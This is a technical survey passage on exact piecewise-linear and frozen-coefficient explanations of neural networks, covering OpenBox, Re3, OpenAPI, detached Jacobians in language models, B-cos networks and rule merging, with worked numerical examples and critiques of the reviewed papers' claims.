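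Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test images from each image dataset. OpenBox reproduced the network's probabilities exactly, which follows from the algebra. LIME's fitted values were somewhat inaccurate for boots and bags and very inaccurate for coats and pullovers. For about half of the images, OpenBox's coefficients had a cosine similarity of 1 with those of the nearest neighbour, because both images lay in the same region. LIME's similarities were much lower.

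In another test, they set the pixels with the largest coefficients to zero and measured how much the constrained network's prediction changed. Predictions changed more with OpenBox's pixels than with LIME's, especially for boots and bags. Most probabilities for boots and bags are close to 0 or 1, so LIME, which fits the probabilities, has little variation to fit. OpenBox avoids this problem by taking its coefficients from the scores.

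The paper left smooth activation functions to future work. Hu (2021), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks from the Perspective of Piecewise Linear Property*, built piecewise linear approximations of networks that use them. The linear rule for each region is exact for the approximation but not for the original network.

### ReLU Region Reasoning

*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) describes a more recent method, ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3), which applies the same algebra to one input at a time. Re3 runs the network, records each layer's mask and multiplies the masked matrices to obtain A and c. It then combines the coefficients with the input values to get each feature's contribution to the class scores, and groups inputs by activation pattern to study the regions.

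Barua and colleagues present Re3 as an alternative to OpenBox and TropEx, another extraction method. They say that both existing methods need a lot of computation because they enumerate every region. This is wrong about OpenBox, which computes only the regions that the data occupy. Chu and colleagues also derive the rule for a single fixed input, by the same calculation as Re3, before they introduce any list of regions. For the same network and input, OpenBox and Re3 return the same coefficients and intercept. Barua and colleagues also say that identifying inactive units reduces the number of regions, but a mask only identifies the region that contains the input.

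Re3 does add software for PyTorch and NumPy, diagrams that trace contributions through individual units, and measurements of regions on more datasets. One diagram, for a network that classifies iris flowers, shows that petal width affects the score for the species virginica mainly through three of the eight units in the first hidden layer, which feed a single unit in the second.

#### Regions in five datasets

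Barua and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer (8 units), two (8 and 4) and three (16, 8 and 4) on five public tabular datasets. The datasets contain measurements of 150 iris flowers and 210 wheat kernels (Seeds), 31,991 readings from phone sensors (AGMP), 253,680 responses to a health survey (CDCDHI) and word statistics for 4,601 emails (Spambase). They used four-fifths of each dataset for training.

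| Dataset | Inputs | Training regions, one layer | Two layers | Three layers | Test regions absent from training, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 12 | 17 | 35 | 2 of 11 |
| Seeds | 7 | 26 | 33 | 52 | 8 of 25 |
| AGMP | 6 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 | 86 of 722 |
| CDCDHI | 16 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 | 77 of 1,035 |
| Spambase | 57 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 | 235 of 507 |

The three-layer networks have 28 hidden units and could have up to 268 million activation patterns, of which the data occupy a tiny fraction. The lists of rules are still long. Spambase has 1,981 rules for about 3,680 training emails, so each rule covers fewer than two on average. At least a quarter of the test emails fall in regions that contain no training emails. A list built from the training data would have no rule for them, although the program could compute one when each email arrived.

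Deeper networks also spread the records more thinly across regions. In the health survey, the most populated region contains 67 per cent of the test records in the one-layer network but 5 per cent in the three-layer network. Standard penalties on weights and activations did not reliably reduce the number of regions, and some networks with a weight penalty had more regions than those without one. But Chu and colleagues used non-negative and sparse weights, which reduced the number of regions in all three of their networks.

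The lists are almost useless as summaries for image data. In networks that take the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit as input, Barua and colleagues counted between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one for each image. For images of clothing, they counted between 4,220 and 8,678. If almost every image has its own region, it hardly matters that explanations within a region are identical, and the cosine similarities of exactly 1 that OpenBox achieved for half its images would be rare.

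They also used a convolutional network to reduce each image to 128 features and applied Re3 only to the layers after it. This cut the number of regions for digits by half to two-thirds. The resulting rules are exact functions of the 128 features, which are harder to read than pixels.

#### Feature rankings and the comparison with SHAP

Re3's contributions, like Viaña's, use zero as the baseline. Barua and colleagues standardised the continuous inputs, so for those features zero is the average in the training data.

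Re3's contributions are exact for the class scores but not for the class probabilities, although the paper claims both. Re3 converts contributions to scores into contributions to probabilities by multiplying by the slope of the softmax function, which changes with the scores. Suppose the gap between two class scores is 2 and comes entirely from the features. The probability of the higher-scoring class is then 0.88, which is 0.38 higher than with no gap. The slope at a gap of 2 is 0.105, so the contributions add up to only 0.21.

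To rank features globally, Re3 averages each feature's contributions over the test records. On the iris data, petal width comes first and petal length second, with the sepal measurements well behind. Barua and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can hide differences between regions. In the two-layer network, for example, the region with mostly virginica flowers depends on the petal measurements, while the region with mostly versicolor flowers depends on sepal length.

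They compared the global rankings with those of LIME and SHAP using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation ranged from 0.75 to 1.00 with SHAP and from 0.48 to 1.00 with LIME. The lowest values for LIME were on Spambase, the dataset with the most features. The text describes perfect agreement on the iris data at every depth, but the results show a correlation of 0.80 with LIME for the two-layer network. With four features, this means that two neighbours in the ranking swapped places.

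This agreement shows that the three methods often rank the same features near the top, even though LIME and SHAP also evaluate the network at inputs outside the region. It can't validate the regional rules, because they are correct by construction.

Another test compared the average importance of each method's top five features with that of its bottom five. The difference was significant for Re3 on Seeds, the health survey and Spambase at every depth. The test is nearly circular, since the ranking determines which features are at the top. It is also badly suited to AGMP, which has only six features, so the top five and bottom five share four.

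To measure repeatability, Barua and colleagues ran each method 50 times with different random seeds on 15 test records per dataset, using the three-layer networks. Re3 always returned the same ranking, as any method without a random step would. The average rank correlation between runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.94 for SHAP and from 0.09 to 0.73 for LIME. Both did worst on Spambase, where LIME's top feature changed 648 times over 750 explanations. These results are a good reason not to rely on a single seed for SHAP or LIME, but they don't measure neighbour consistency.

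#### How far a rule can be used

Inside a region, the rule gives the exact effect of changing an input, so a user can answer "what if" questions by arithmetic. The rule may not hold across a border, so Barua and colleagues estimated how far each iris flower lies from the nearest one. After a change of 0.5 in the standardised inputs, 27 per cent of the test flowers would stay in their region in the one-layer network, compared with 7 per cent in the three-layer network. The median distance to a border was 0.145 with two layers and 0.109 with three.

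The figures for two and three layers should be treated with caution. The published formula divides the size of a unit's weighted sum by the length of that unit's own weight vector. This gives the correct distance for the first hidden layer, but units in later layers receive the previous layer's outputs, so for them the formula measures distance in those outputs instead of the inputs. For example, suppose the first layer multiplies an input by 10, and a unit in the second layer switches off when the result falls by 1. Lowering the input by 0.1 would switch the unit off, but the formula would give a distance of 1. Dividing by the length of the unit's boundary features, which OpenBox already computes, gives the correct distance.

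### How the number of regions grows

*On polytopes* gives a simple example in which the number of regions grows exponentially. A layer has one ReLU unit for each of d inputs, and each unit receives only its own input. Two input vectors are in the same region only if their signs match in every position, so there are 2^d regions. Ten inputs give 1,024 regions, and the 784 pixels of a small image give about 10^236, which would take any algorithm too long to list.

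Researchers have studied these counts as a measure of how complicated a network can be. *A Tropical Approach to Neural Networks with Piecewise Linear Activations* (2018) derived upper bounds on them and introduced a sampling method for estimating the count in a single layer. It uses tropical algebra, in which the maximum replaces addition and ordinary addition replaces multiplication. ReLU fits this algebra because it is the maximum of 0 and a weighted sum.

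In tropical terms, a ReLU network is the difference between two maxima of linear functions. The running example is

f = max(0, 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2) − max(0, x1 − x2)

and each regional rule is a term from the first maximum minus a term from the second. TropEx, by Trimmel, Petzka and Sminchisescu (2021), extracts linear terms of this kind from a trained network. According to its abstract, it does so "based on data", which casts doubt on the description of TropEx as a full enumeration in the paper on Re3. Trimmel and colleagues wanted to find out what information the coefficients contain and how it relates to performance on new data. They applied the algorithm to convolutional and fully connected networks and found significant differences in how the two types use their linear regions to generalise.

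*A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks* (2024) gives an algorithm that computes the exact linear regions of any ReLU network as unions of polyhedra. Unions are needed because different activation patterns can produce the same linear function, for instance when a unit's outgoing weights are all zero. Such an algorithm may still be practical only for small networks.

Many purposes require knowing only the regions along a path. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed ExactLine, which divides a line segment between two inputs into the pieces on which the network is linear. In the running example, the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 1) has two pieces. The rule is −x1 + x2 on the first third and x1 + 3·x2 − 2 on the rest.

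### Recovering a rule through an API

All of these methods need the network's weights, but many companies offer their models only through an API, which accepts inputs and returns predictions. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) showed that the predictions alone can be enough to recover a regional rule. The paper's method, OpenAPI, requires the probability of each class.

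For two classes, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals the difference between their scores. Inside a region, this difference is a linear function of the d inputs, with d coefficients and one intercept, so querying d + 1 points in the region gives enough equations to solve for them. The solution gives the difference between the two classes' coefficients. Each class's own coefficients cannot be recovered, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

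Someone without the weights can't tell whether the points all lie in one region, so OpenAPI queries one extra point to check. If all d + 2 equations have a common solution, the rule is correct with probability 1. Otherwise, at least one point lies in a different region, and the method halves the size of the neighbourhood and draws new points.

Suppose an API returns the probability of the first of two classes, and the output f of the running example is the score difference. At (2, 1) the probability is 0.953, so f is the logarithm of 0.953/0.047, which is 3. If the other two points are (2.1, 1) and (1, 2), where f is 3.1 and 4, solving the three equations gives x1 + 2·x2 − 1. This rule fits all three points but is wrong, because (1, 2) lies in another region. A fourth point, (2, 1.1), reveals the error, since the rule predicts 3.2 there and f is 3.3. If all four points come from a smaller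 neighbourhood of (2, 1), solving the equations gives x1 + 3·x2 − 2, which fits all four.

Cong and colleagues tested OpenAPI on 1,000 images of digits and 1,000 of clothing. The models were logistic model trees, which have a linear classifier at each leaf, and ReLU networks with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 units. For the networks, they used OpenBox to obtain the true coefficients. OpenAPI's points always ended up in a single region, and its coefficients were closer to the true ones than those of the competing methods. A method with a fixed step of 0.0001 drew points from more than one region for 0.5 per cent of the clothing images and 1 per cent of the digits.

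OpenAPI needed between 10 and 11 rounds on average to explain a network's prediction. Each round queries 785 new points for an image of 784 pixels, so an average explanation takes more than 8,000 queries. This could be impractical if the provider charges for each query or limits the number of queries.

The guarantee of probability 1 also assumes exact arithmetic. When a probability is extremely close to 1, small changes to the input barely affect it, so rounding errors can dominate the solution. Very small neighbourhoods also make the equations harder to solve accurately. If an API rounded its probabilities to three decimals, the equations could be inconsistent even inside one region. OpenAPI would not work if the API returned only the winning class.

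Cong and colleagues also found that OpenAPI gave more similar coefficients for neighbouring images than the gradient methods did, of which Integrated Gradients was the most consistent. The comparison probably depends on whether the gradients are taken of the class probabilities or of the scores. For each class, OpenAPI averages the differences between that class's coefficients and those of every other class, with equal weights. The gradient of a probability combines the same differences but weights each competing class by its probability, so its direction can vary within a linear region, where the gradients of the scores would be constant.

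Each rule that OpenAPI recovers is an exact copy of part of the provider's model, and Cong and colleagues named reverse engineering as their next goal. Cryptanalysts have tried to recover whole networks. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) relies on the same property of ReLU networks, that several consecutive layers collapse into one linear function near a given input. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) also starts from this local linear function, but does not require the attacker to know the number and size of the layers.

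## Transformers and other networks that are not piecewise linear

A ReLU network follows one linear rule throughout a region because each ReLU unit multiplies its sum by a constant, 0 or 1, until the input crosses a border. Most current language models are transformers, whose multipliers change continuously with the input, so they have no such regions. A transformer still has a local linear function at each input, which automatic differentiation can compute. Some researchers prefer a different linear summary that has no constant term. Both reproduce the output exactly at that input and are easy to confuse, but their coefficients can differ, even in sign.

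### Which parts keep a network piecewise linear

A convolutional layer computes the same small weighted sum at every position in an image, so it is a linear layer with repeated weights. Batch normalisation is also linear at prediction time. Max-pooling outputs the largest number in a group. If the group is (3, 1, 2, 0), the output equals the first number for as long as that number stays the largest. Each region therefore needs extra inequalities to specify which number is largest, but the rule inside it is still exact. A convolutional classifier with ReLU and max-pooling therefore has an exact linear rule for its class scores in each region.

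A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Three of its usual parts are not piecewise linear:

- Attention passes information between tokens. It compares the vectors of two tokens to get a score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to add up further vectors, called values. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so attention multiplies functions of the input by each other.
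- Layer normalisation divides each token's vector by a measure of its own size or spread, where batch normalisation would use a fixed number. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged.
- Smooth gated activations multiply a number by a gate that varies with the input. Swish, for example, is x·sigmoid(x). ReLU also multiplies x by a gate, but its gate is always 0 or 1.

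### Freezing the coefficients

Each of these parts can be written as A(x)·x, where the factor A(x) depends on the input. The frozen-coefficient construction runs the model on one input, records all these factors (the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the gates), and treats them as constants. Only multiplication by constants and addition remain, so the layers collapse into a single linear map, as they do in a ReLU network. If the model's layers have no biases, the map has no constant either:

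y = M1·x1 + M2·x2 + … + Mk·xk

Here x1 to xk are the embeddings of the k tokens, M1 to Mk are their matrices, and y is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. The matrices depend on the whole text, so a different text needs new ones.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) applied this construction to complete language models. It built on work by Mohan and colleagues on image-denoising networks without biases, and by Elhage and colleagues on small transformers that contained only attention. The software library PyTorch has an operation called "detach", which treats a quantity as a constant when calculating derivatives. Golden detached the frozen factors and then used PyTorch to compute the derivatives, which gives the matrices above. He calls them the detached Jacobian. Detaching changes only the derivatives, so the model's predictions stay the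 same.

### Why the frozen map is not the tangent

For Swish, the frozen map and the tangent have different slopes. At x = 2, the gate is sigmoid(2) = 0.881, so the frozen map is 0.881·x. The tangent is 1.091·x − 0.420, and its slope is larger because raising x also opens the gate further.

| x | Swish | Frozen map | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
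| 2.2 | 1.981 | 1.938 | 1.980 |
| 3 | 2.858 | 2.642 | 2.852 |

Both functions are exact at 2, but at 3 the frozen map is off by 0.215 and the tangent by 0.005. Moving from 2.2 to 2.1 halves the distance to 2. This only halves the frozen map's error, from 0.043 to 0.021, but cuts the tangent's error to about a quarter. The frozen map therefore lacks the first-order accuracy of a Taylor expansion.

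Freezing the attention weights can reverse the sign of a coefficient. Suppose an attention layer draws on two tokens, each represented by one number, x1 or x2, that serves as both its score and its value. If x1 is 2 and x2 is 0, the weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is 0.881·2 + 0.119·0 = 1.762. Raising x2 lowers the output, initially at a rate of 0.091, because it shifts weight from the first token to the second. But in the frozen map, 0.881·x1 + 0.119·x2, the coefficient of x2 is positive. When x2 is 0.5, the output is 1.726, while the frozen map gives 1.821.

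Freezing attention omits the term for changes in the attention weights. *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) freezes attention to simplify a training calculation, and describes this as an approximation that is exact only when the omitted term is zero. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) also omits the term, and describes its argument for doing so as heuristic.

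Different frozen maps can often reconstruct the same output exactly, because there is a choice of which factor to freeze. Llama 3 uses an activation called SwiGLU, which multiplies Swish(u) by v, where u and v are two weighted sums of the same inputs. If u = 2 and v = 3, the output is 1.762·3 = 5.285. Golden freezes Swish(u), so the map is 1.762·v and u gets no coefficient. Freezing v and the gate inside Swish instead would give 2.642·u, which also equals 5.285. The frozen map therefore depends on how the formula is written as well as on the function it computes, so, unlike the local linear function, it does not satisfy implementation invariance.

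The frozen map is more like an attribution than a set of slopes. It divides the whole output among the tokens, whereas the tangent leaves a constant that isn't assigned to any token. The frozen map is useful for accounting for one prediction, but finding the effect of a small change requires the tangent.

### What Golden found in language models

Golden tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. With 64-bit numbers, the reconstructed output differed from the model's output by less than 10⁻¹³ of the output's size. His first version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), tested models up to a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers. The errors shrink as the arithmetic becomes more precise, so they are rounding errors. These results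 confirm that the software does the algebra correctly. They are not evidence that the matrices explain anything, because the algebra guarantees the match for any model of this form.

Golden also multiplied the ordinary Jacobian by the input embeddings and found that the result was far from the output. This calculation omits the tangent's constant, so the mismatch is not a failure of the tangent. In the Swish example, omitting the constant of −0.420 would give 2.182 instead of 1.762.

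#### Reading the matrices

The matrices are too large to read directly. An embedding in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 numbers, so each token has a matrix of 9.4 million coefficients, and a prompt of eight tokens has about 75 million. Golden summarised them by singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into patterns, each with a strength (the singular value). Each pattern measures how far the input points in one direction (the right singular vector) and adds a multiple of another direction (the left singular vector) to the output.

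Golden measured the concentration of each matrix by its stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A stable rank of 1 means a single pattern accounts for the entire matrix. Over 100 short phrases, the average for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. He concludes that a few patterns can approximate the whole computation. This is plausible, but the accuracy of the approximation also depends on the embedding, because a strong pattern contributes little if the embedding is nearly perpendicular to its input direction.

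Golden then looked for the tokens closest to each direction. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The left singular vectors corresponded to possible next words such as "most" and "first". The right singular vectors corresponded to words in the prompt, including "bridge" and "Marin", and to other words with no clear connection to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, which predicts "only", the vectors for the early layers were unintelligible, but recognisable concepts such as bridges and highways appeared by layer 25.

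These lists can be interpreted in many ways. Golden describes one group of words from the last layer as locations with notable bridges, but it consists of Kuwait, Nile, Edmonton, Saskatchewan and Tulsa. He also judged that in 14 of the 100 phrases, Llama's secondary vectors were more abstract and Qwen's more concrete. A test in which people sorted the lists without knowing which model they came from would be more convincing.

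#### Steering with a frozen matrix

In a pilot experiment, Golden used a frozen matrix to change what a model writes. He computed the matrix at an intermediate layer for a phrase like "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's values. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B described a trail of that name in the Grand Canyon.

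Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture semantic content. In a later forum comment, he attributes the effect to the matrices being exact rather than approximate. But they are exact only for the phrase about the Golden Gate, and steering applies them to other text. A simpler explanation is that a matrix dominated by one output direction pushes almost any input towards that direction. The usual way to steer a model, adding a fixed vector to a layer, also pushes inputs towards one direction, so a fair test would compare the two methods.

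#### How far the matrices apply

Golden calls the model "pointwise" linear, not piecewise linear, and writes that the matrices would be very different a short distance from the input. He considers this less important for language models because a prompt consists of whole tokens, so most points near an embedding do not correspond to any word. However, people do ask what the model would predict if the prompt said "tunnel" instead of "bridge". The matrices for "bridge" cannot be used to work this out, because replacing the word changes the attention weights and gates, so the model would have to be run again.

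Computation is another limit. Computing the full set of matrices for eight tokens took about 10 seconds in Llama 3.2 3B and about 20 seconds in Qwen 3 14B. Golden implemented an approximate method that finds only the strongest patterns, and used it to find the top 16 for prompts of up to 100 tokens in Gemma 3 4B.

His forum comment also contrasts the detached Jacobian with the Jacobian lens, a newer tool for reading a language model's internal vectors as words. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the lens uses the ordinary Jacobian averaged over tokens. The detached Jacobian instead leaves out part of each derivative. Golden argues that the lens identifies which variables a model represents, while the detached Jacobian shows how the model computes them for a particular prompt.

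### Extensions to biology

The biotechnology company Arcadia Science has applied equivalent linear mappings to smaller networks. *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) describes their use with UMAP embeddings, which lay out complex data on a two-dimensional map, and in predicting an organism's traits from its genes. Bell, Cheveralls and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network*, tested the second use on simulated data, which suit the test well because the true effects are known. They report that the mapping recovered both the separate effects of genes and their interactions, even with substantial environmental noise.

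Arcadia's networks use ReLU or a closely related activation function and have no biases. This makes the mapping much more informative than in a transformer, because the frozen map and the tangent are the same function, which holds throughout a region. Without biases, the running example's rule at (2, 1) would be x1 + 3·x2, with no constant. However, these networks can only represent functions whose output is zero at zero and doubles whenever all the inputs double.

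The contributions computed by Glass Box UMAP, the software for the first use, add up exactly to the output. Its documentation claims that they avoid the approximation error of SHAP and LIME. But SHAP and LIME estimate different quantities, so calculating the contributions without error does not make them more accurate versions of SHAP or LIME values.

### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) note in *B-cos Networks* that the exact linear summaries of ReLU networks are generally hard for people to interpret. They therefore changed the network so that training would produce readable summaries.

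An ordinary unit without a bias computes the product of three numbers: the length of its weight vector, the length of its input vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit fixes the weight vector's length at 1 and raises the size of the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign:

output = ‖x‖ · |cos|^B · sign(cos)

For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. The weights (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the unit's output is 5 for any B. With weights (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6, and the output is 3 when B = 1 but 1.8 when B = 2. A unit can therefore produce a large output only if its weights resemble the input. Böhle and colleagues train the network with a loss that rewards a large score for the correct class, which pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

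A B-cos layer is also an input-dependent matrix times its input, so the layers multiply into one matrix. For images, Böhle and colleagues display the matrix row for a class as a colour picture. They converted four standard image classifiers and report accuracy similar to that of the originals on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Alignment makes this matrix easier to read, but the matrix is still a frozen map, not a tangent. For the unit with weights (1, 0) and B = 2, the frozen coefficients at (3, 4) are (0.6, 0), which suggests that the second input has no effect. But raising the second input lowers the output at a rate of 0.288, because it turns the input vector away from the weight vector.

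#### B-cos language models and their cost

The first B-cos networks had to be trained from scratch. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) showed how to convert already trained image models, and *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) did the same for BERT and two related language models. Wang and colleagues removed the biases, replaced the linear layers with B-cos layers, set B to 1.5, and trained the converted models to classify texts.

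With BERT, accuracy fell by about one percentage point on news topics and hate speech, and by 4.21 points on film reviews, from 94.06 to 89.85 per cent. Additional pre-training on unlabelled text raised accuracy on film reviews to as much as 91.75 per cent.

Wang and colleagues tested the explanations by masking the tokens ranked as most important and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. On average, it fell 14.63 points more than with the best competing method on ordinary BERT. Part of this difference comes from the model, since LIME also did much better on news and film reviews when it explained the B-cos model. On that model, the built-in explanations beat LIME by 6.2 points on news and 5.3 on reviews.

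In another test, they joined passages from different classes and checked whether the explanation for each class highlighted the passage from that class. The paper describes B-cos explanations as consistently more faithful, but on film reviews a Shapley-value method applied to ordinary BERT scored slightly higher, 71.29 against 70.27. Five annotators found the B-cos explanations easier to understand than those of three other methods, and they were about nine times faster to compute than those of the fastest alternative.

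Stronger alignment can make a model worse by strengthening a bias. Among hate-speech examples containing the word "black", 49 per cent were labelled positive. Ordinary BERT classified 53 per cent as positive, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 classified 57 per cent, and the one with B = 2.5 classified 74 per cent. Wang and colleagues point out that readable explanations can help people notice such a bias.

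They used encoder models, which classify text instead of generating it, so the losses in accuracy may not apply to chatbots. *FaCT* (2025) combines B-cos layers with sparse autoencoders, which extract concepts from a network's internal values, so that the concepts' contributions reproduce the class scores. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extends B-cos layers to networks that process graphs, such as molecules.

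## Reducing many local rules to one linear function

Even a small ReLU network can have too many regional rules for anyone to read. Merging rules that are nearly the same shortens the list. A more drastic option is to replace the whole list with the single linear function that comes closest to the network over a dataset. Both are approximations, so it matters how much accuracy each one loses.

### Merging similar rules

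*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) presents Aletheia, a Python package that extracts the regional rules for a network's training data and then merges them. Two of its developers worked at the bank Wells Fargo, and the paper's main case study is about predicting mortgage defaults.

Aletheia first finds the centre of each region by averaging the training inputs in it, and links each region to those with the nearest centres. It repeatedly merges the groups of rules with the most similar coefficients and intercepts, but only if they are linked, which prevents it from merging similar rules from distant parts of the input space. It tries several final numbers of groups, from 1 to 20. It merges any group with too few training records (fewer than 30, for example) into the nearest large group. Finally, it fits a new linear or logistic regression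 to the records in each group.

The final step fits new regressions to the recorded outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaulted, instead of to the network's outputs. A merged rule is therefore a new model of the data in one part of the input space, and the network only determines the boundaries of that part. Sudjianto and colleagues report how well the merged rules predict outcomes, but not how closely they reproduce the network's outputs. Their claim that the merged rules offer an "exact and consistent" interpretation is true of the merged model, but not of the original network.

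They tested Aletheia on two artificial datasets and two real ones. ChirpWave is a noisy wave whose frequency changes along a single input, and CoCircles has two classes of points arranged in concentric circles. BostonHouse contains 506 house prices with 13 inputs, and FicoHeloc contains 9,871 credit records with 35 inputs. The networks had four hidden layers of 40 units, except the BostonHouse network, which had two hidden layers of 20.

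The number of regional rules in the table comes from one trained network, and all other figures are averages over 100 repetitions. The test scores for ChirpWave and BostonHouse are mean squared errors, so lower is better. The test scores for the two classification tasks are AUCs, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

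| Dataset | Regional rules | Groups after merging | Original network | Merged rules | Flattened network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChirpWave (error) | 64 | 10.3 | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 0.0839 |
| BostonHouse (error) | 155 | 4.0 | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 0.0087 |
| CoCircles (AUC) | 530 | 9.4 | 0.917 | 0.872 | 0.885 |
| FicoHeloc (AUC) | 7,423 | 1.6 | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.796 |

The merged rules can then be turned into a flattened network, which has a single hidden layer with one ReLU unit for each group. Each unit starts with the coefficients and intercept of its group's rule. Sudjianto and colleagues then fit the output layer and train the whole network a little more. On all four datasets, the flattened network beat a network of the same size that started from random weights, so the merged rules are a useful starting point for training. But the flattened network is no longer a list of separate rules,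 because several hidden units can be active for the same input.

Merging reduced accuracy most on the datasets with the most curved patterns. The error on ChirpWave rose by almost half, and the AUC on CoCircles fell by 0.045. The paper still describes the results on these datasets as close to the network's. No straight line separates two concentric circles, so a short list of linear rules can only approximate the border between them.

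The credit records are the opposite case. The network had 7,423 rules for about 7,900 training records, and 98 per cent of its regions contained only one record or only one class. Merging the regions often left a single group, and one logistic regression then predicted as well as the network; its AUC was 0.005 higher, which is less than the variation between repetitions. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that a deep network is needlessly complicated for this dataset. That is reasonable as a conclusion about the data, but it does not show that the network itself was nearly linear, because two models with the same AUC can disagree about many individual borrowers.

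#### The mortgage case

The mortgage study used a network with 55 inputs and two hidden layers of five units each. The data had been altered for confidentiality and balanced between defaults and non-defaults. The training data occupied 62 regions, and merging these into three groups raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839.

The largest group contains 85 per cent of the training records, and its rule depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. In the second group, 90 per cent of the borrowers defaulted, and the most important input is whether the borrower was already behind on payments. In the third group, 15 per cent defaulted, and the most important input is whether the loan dates from before or after the financial crisis. The prediction's time horizon has opposite effects in the second and third groups, which a single linear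 function would have to blend.

However, one linear function ranked these borrowers by risk as well as three did. The rule for the largest group had an AUC of 0.854 on all the training records, compared with 0.853 for the three rules together. Even before merging, the exact rule from the network's most populated region had an AUC of 0.834 on the same records, compared with 0.848 for the whole network.

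The three rules are short enough to read, but finding which one applies to a borrower still requires the original network and a table that assigns each of the network's regions to a group. Because a group can combine several regions, it may not be convex. There may therefore be no simple inequalities to explain why an input falls under a merged rule, as there are for a regional rule.

### Fitting one function by least squares

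Merging all the local rules into one gives a global linear function, but least squares finds the best one more directly. It chooses the coefficients β and the intercept c of g(x) = c + β·x to minimise the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over the dataset.

At the minimum, no small change in the intercept can reduce this average, which means that the errors f(x) − g(x) must average zero. No small change in a coefficient can reduce it either, so the errors must also be uncorrelated with every input. Solving these equations gives

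β = Cov(x)⁻¹ · Cov(x, f)
c = mean of f − β · (mean of x)

Cov(x) is the table of variances and covariances of the inputs, and Cov(x, f) lists the covariance of each input with the network's output. With a single input, β is its covariance with the output divided by its variance. With several inputs, the inverse of Cov(x) accounts for inputs that vary together. If an input never varies, such as a pixel that is always black, the inverse does not exist and the data do not determine that input's coefficient.

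The calculation is ordinary linear regression with the network's outputs in place of the recorded outcomes. Those outputs contain no noise, so every error comes from the network's nonlinearity.

Take the running example at the four points (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). The network outputs 0 at the first three and 3 at the last. The two inputs are uncorrelated in this small dataset, so each coefficient can be calculated on its own. The covariance of x1 with the output is 0.75 and its variance is 1, which gives a coefficient of 0.75. For x2, the covariance is 0.375 and the variance is 0.25, which gives 1.5. The average output is 0.75 and the average inputs are 1 and 0.5, so the intercept is 0.75 − 0.75·1 − 1.5·0.5 = −0.75. The global linear function is therefore

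g = 0.75·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.75

| Input | Network | Global linear function | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

The squared errors add up to 2.25, and the squared differences between the network's outputs and their average add up to 6.75. R² is therefore 1 − 2.25/6.75 = 2/3. The function is wrong at all four points, and its coefficients do not match those of any of the network's four regional rules, but no other linear function has a smaller squared error on this dataset.

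### When the average slope is the best slope

Another way to get a single set of coefficients is to average the coefficients of the local linear functions at many inputs. The average generally differs from the least-squares answer. Of the four points above, two fall under the rule x1 + 3·x2 − 2 and two under the rule that always gives 0. The averages are 0.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2, whereas least squares gives 0.75 and 1.5.

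The two methods give the same coefficients if the inputs follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. This is a consequence of Stein's lemma, which states that for such inputs

Cov(x, f) = Cov(x) · (average gradient of f)

Substituting this into the formula for β cancels Cov(x) and its inverse, leaving only the average gradient. For one input with mean 0 and variance 1, the lemma follows from integration by parts. The normal density p(x) has the derivative −x·p(x), so

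∫ x·f(x)·p(x) dx = ∫ f′(x)·p(x) dx

The left side is the covariance of x and f, and the right side is the average slope. The lemma holds for ReLU networks because their outputs are continuous and the inputs where their slope is undefined have probability zero. So for normally distributed inputs, the best global coefficients are the averages of the regional coefficients, weighted by each region's probability.

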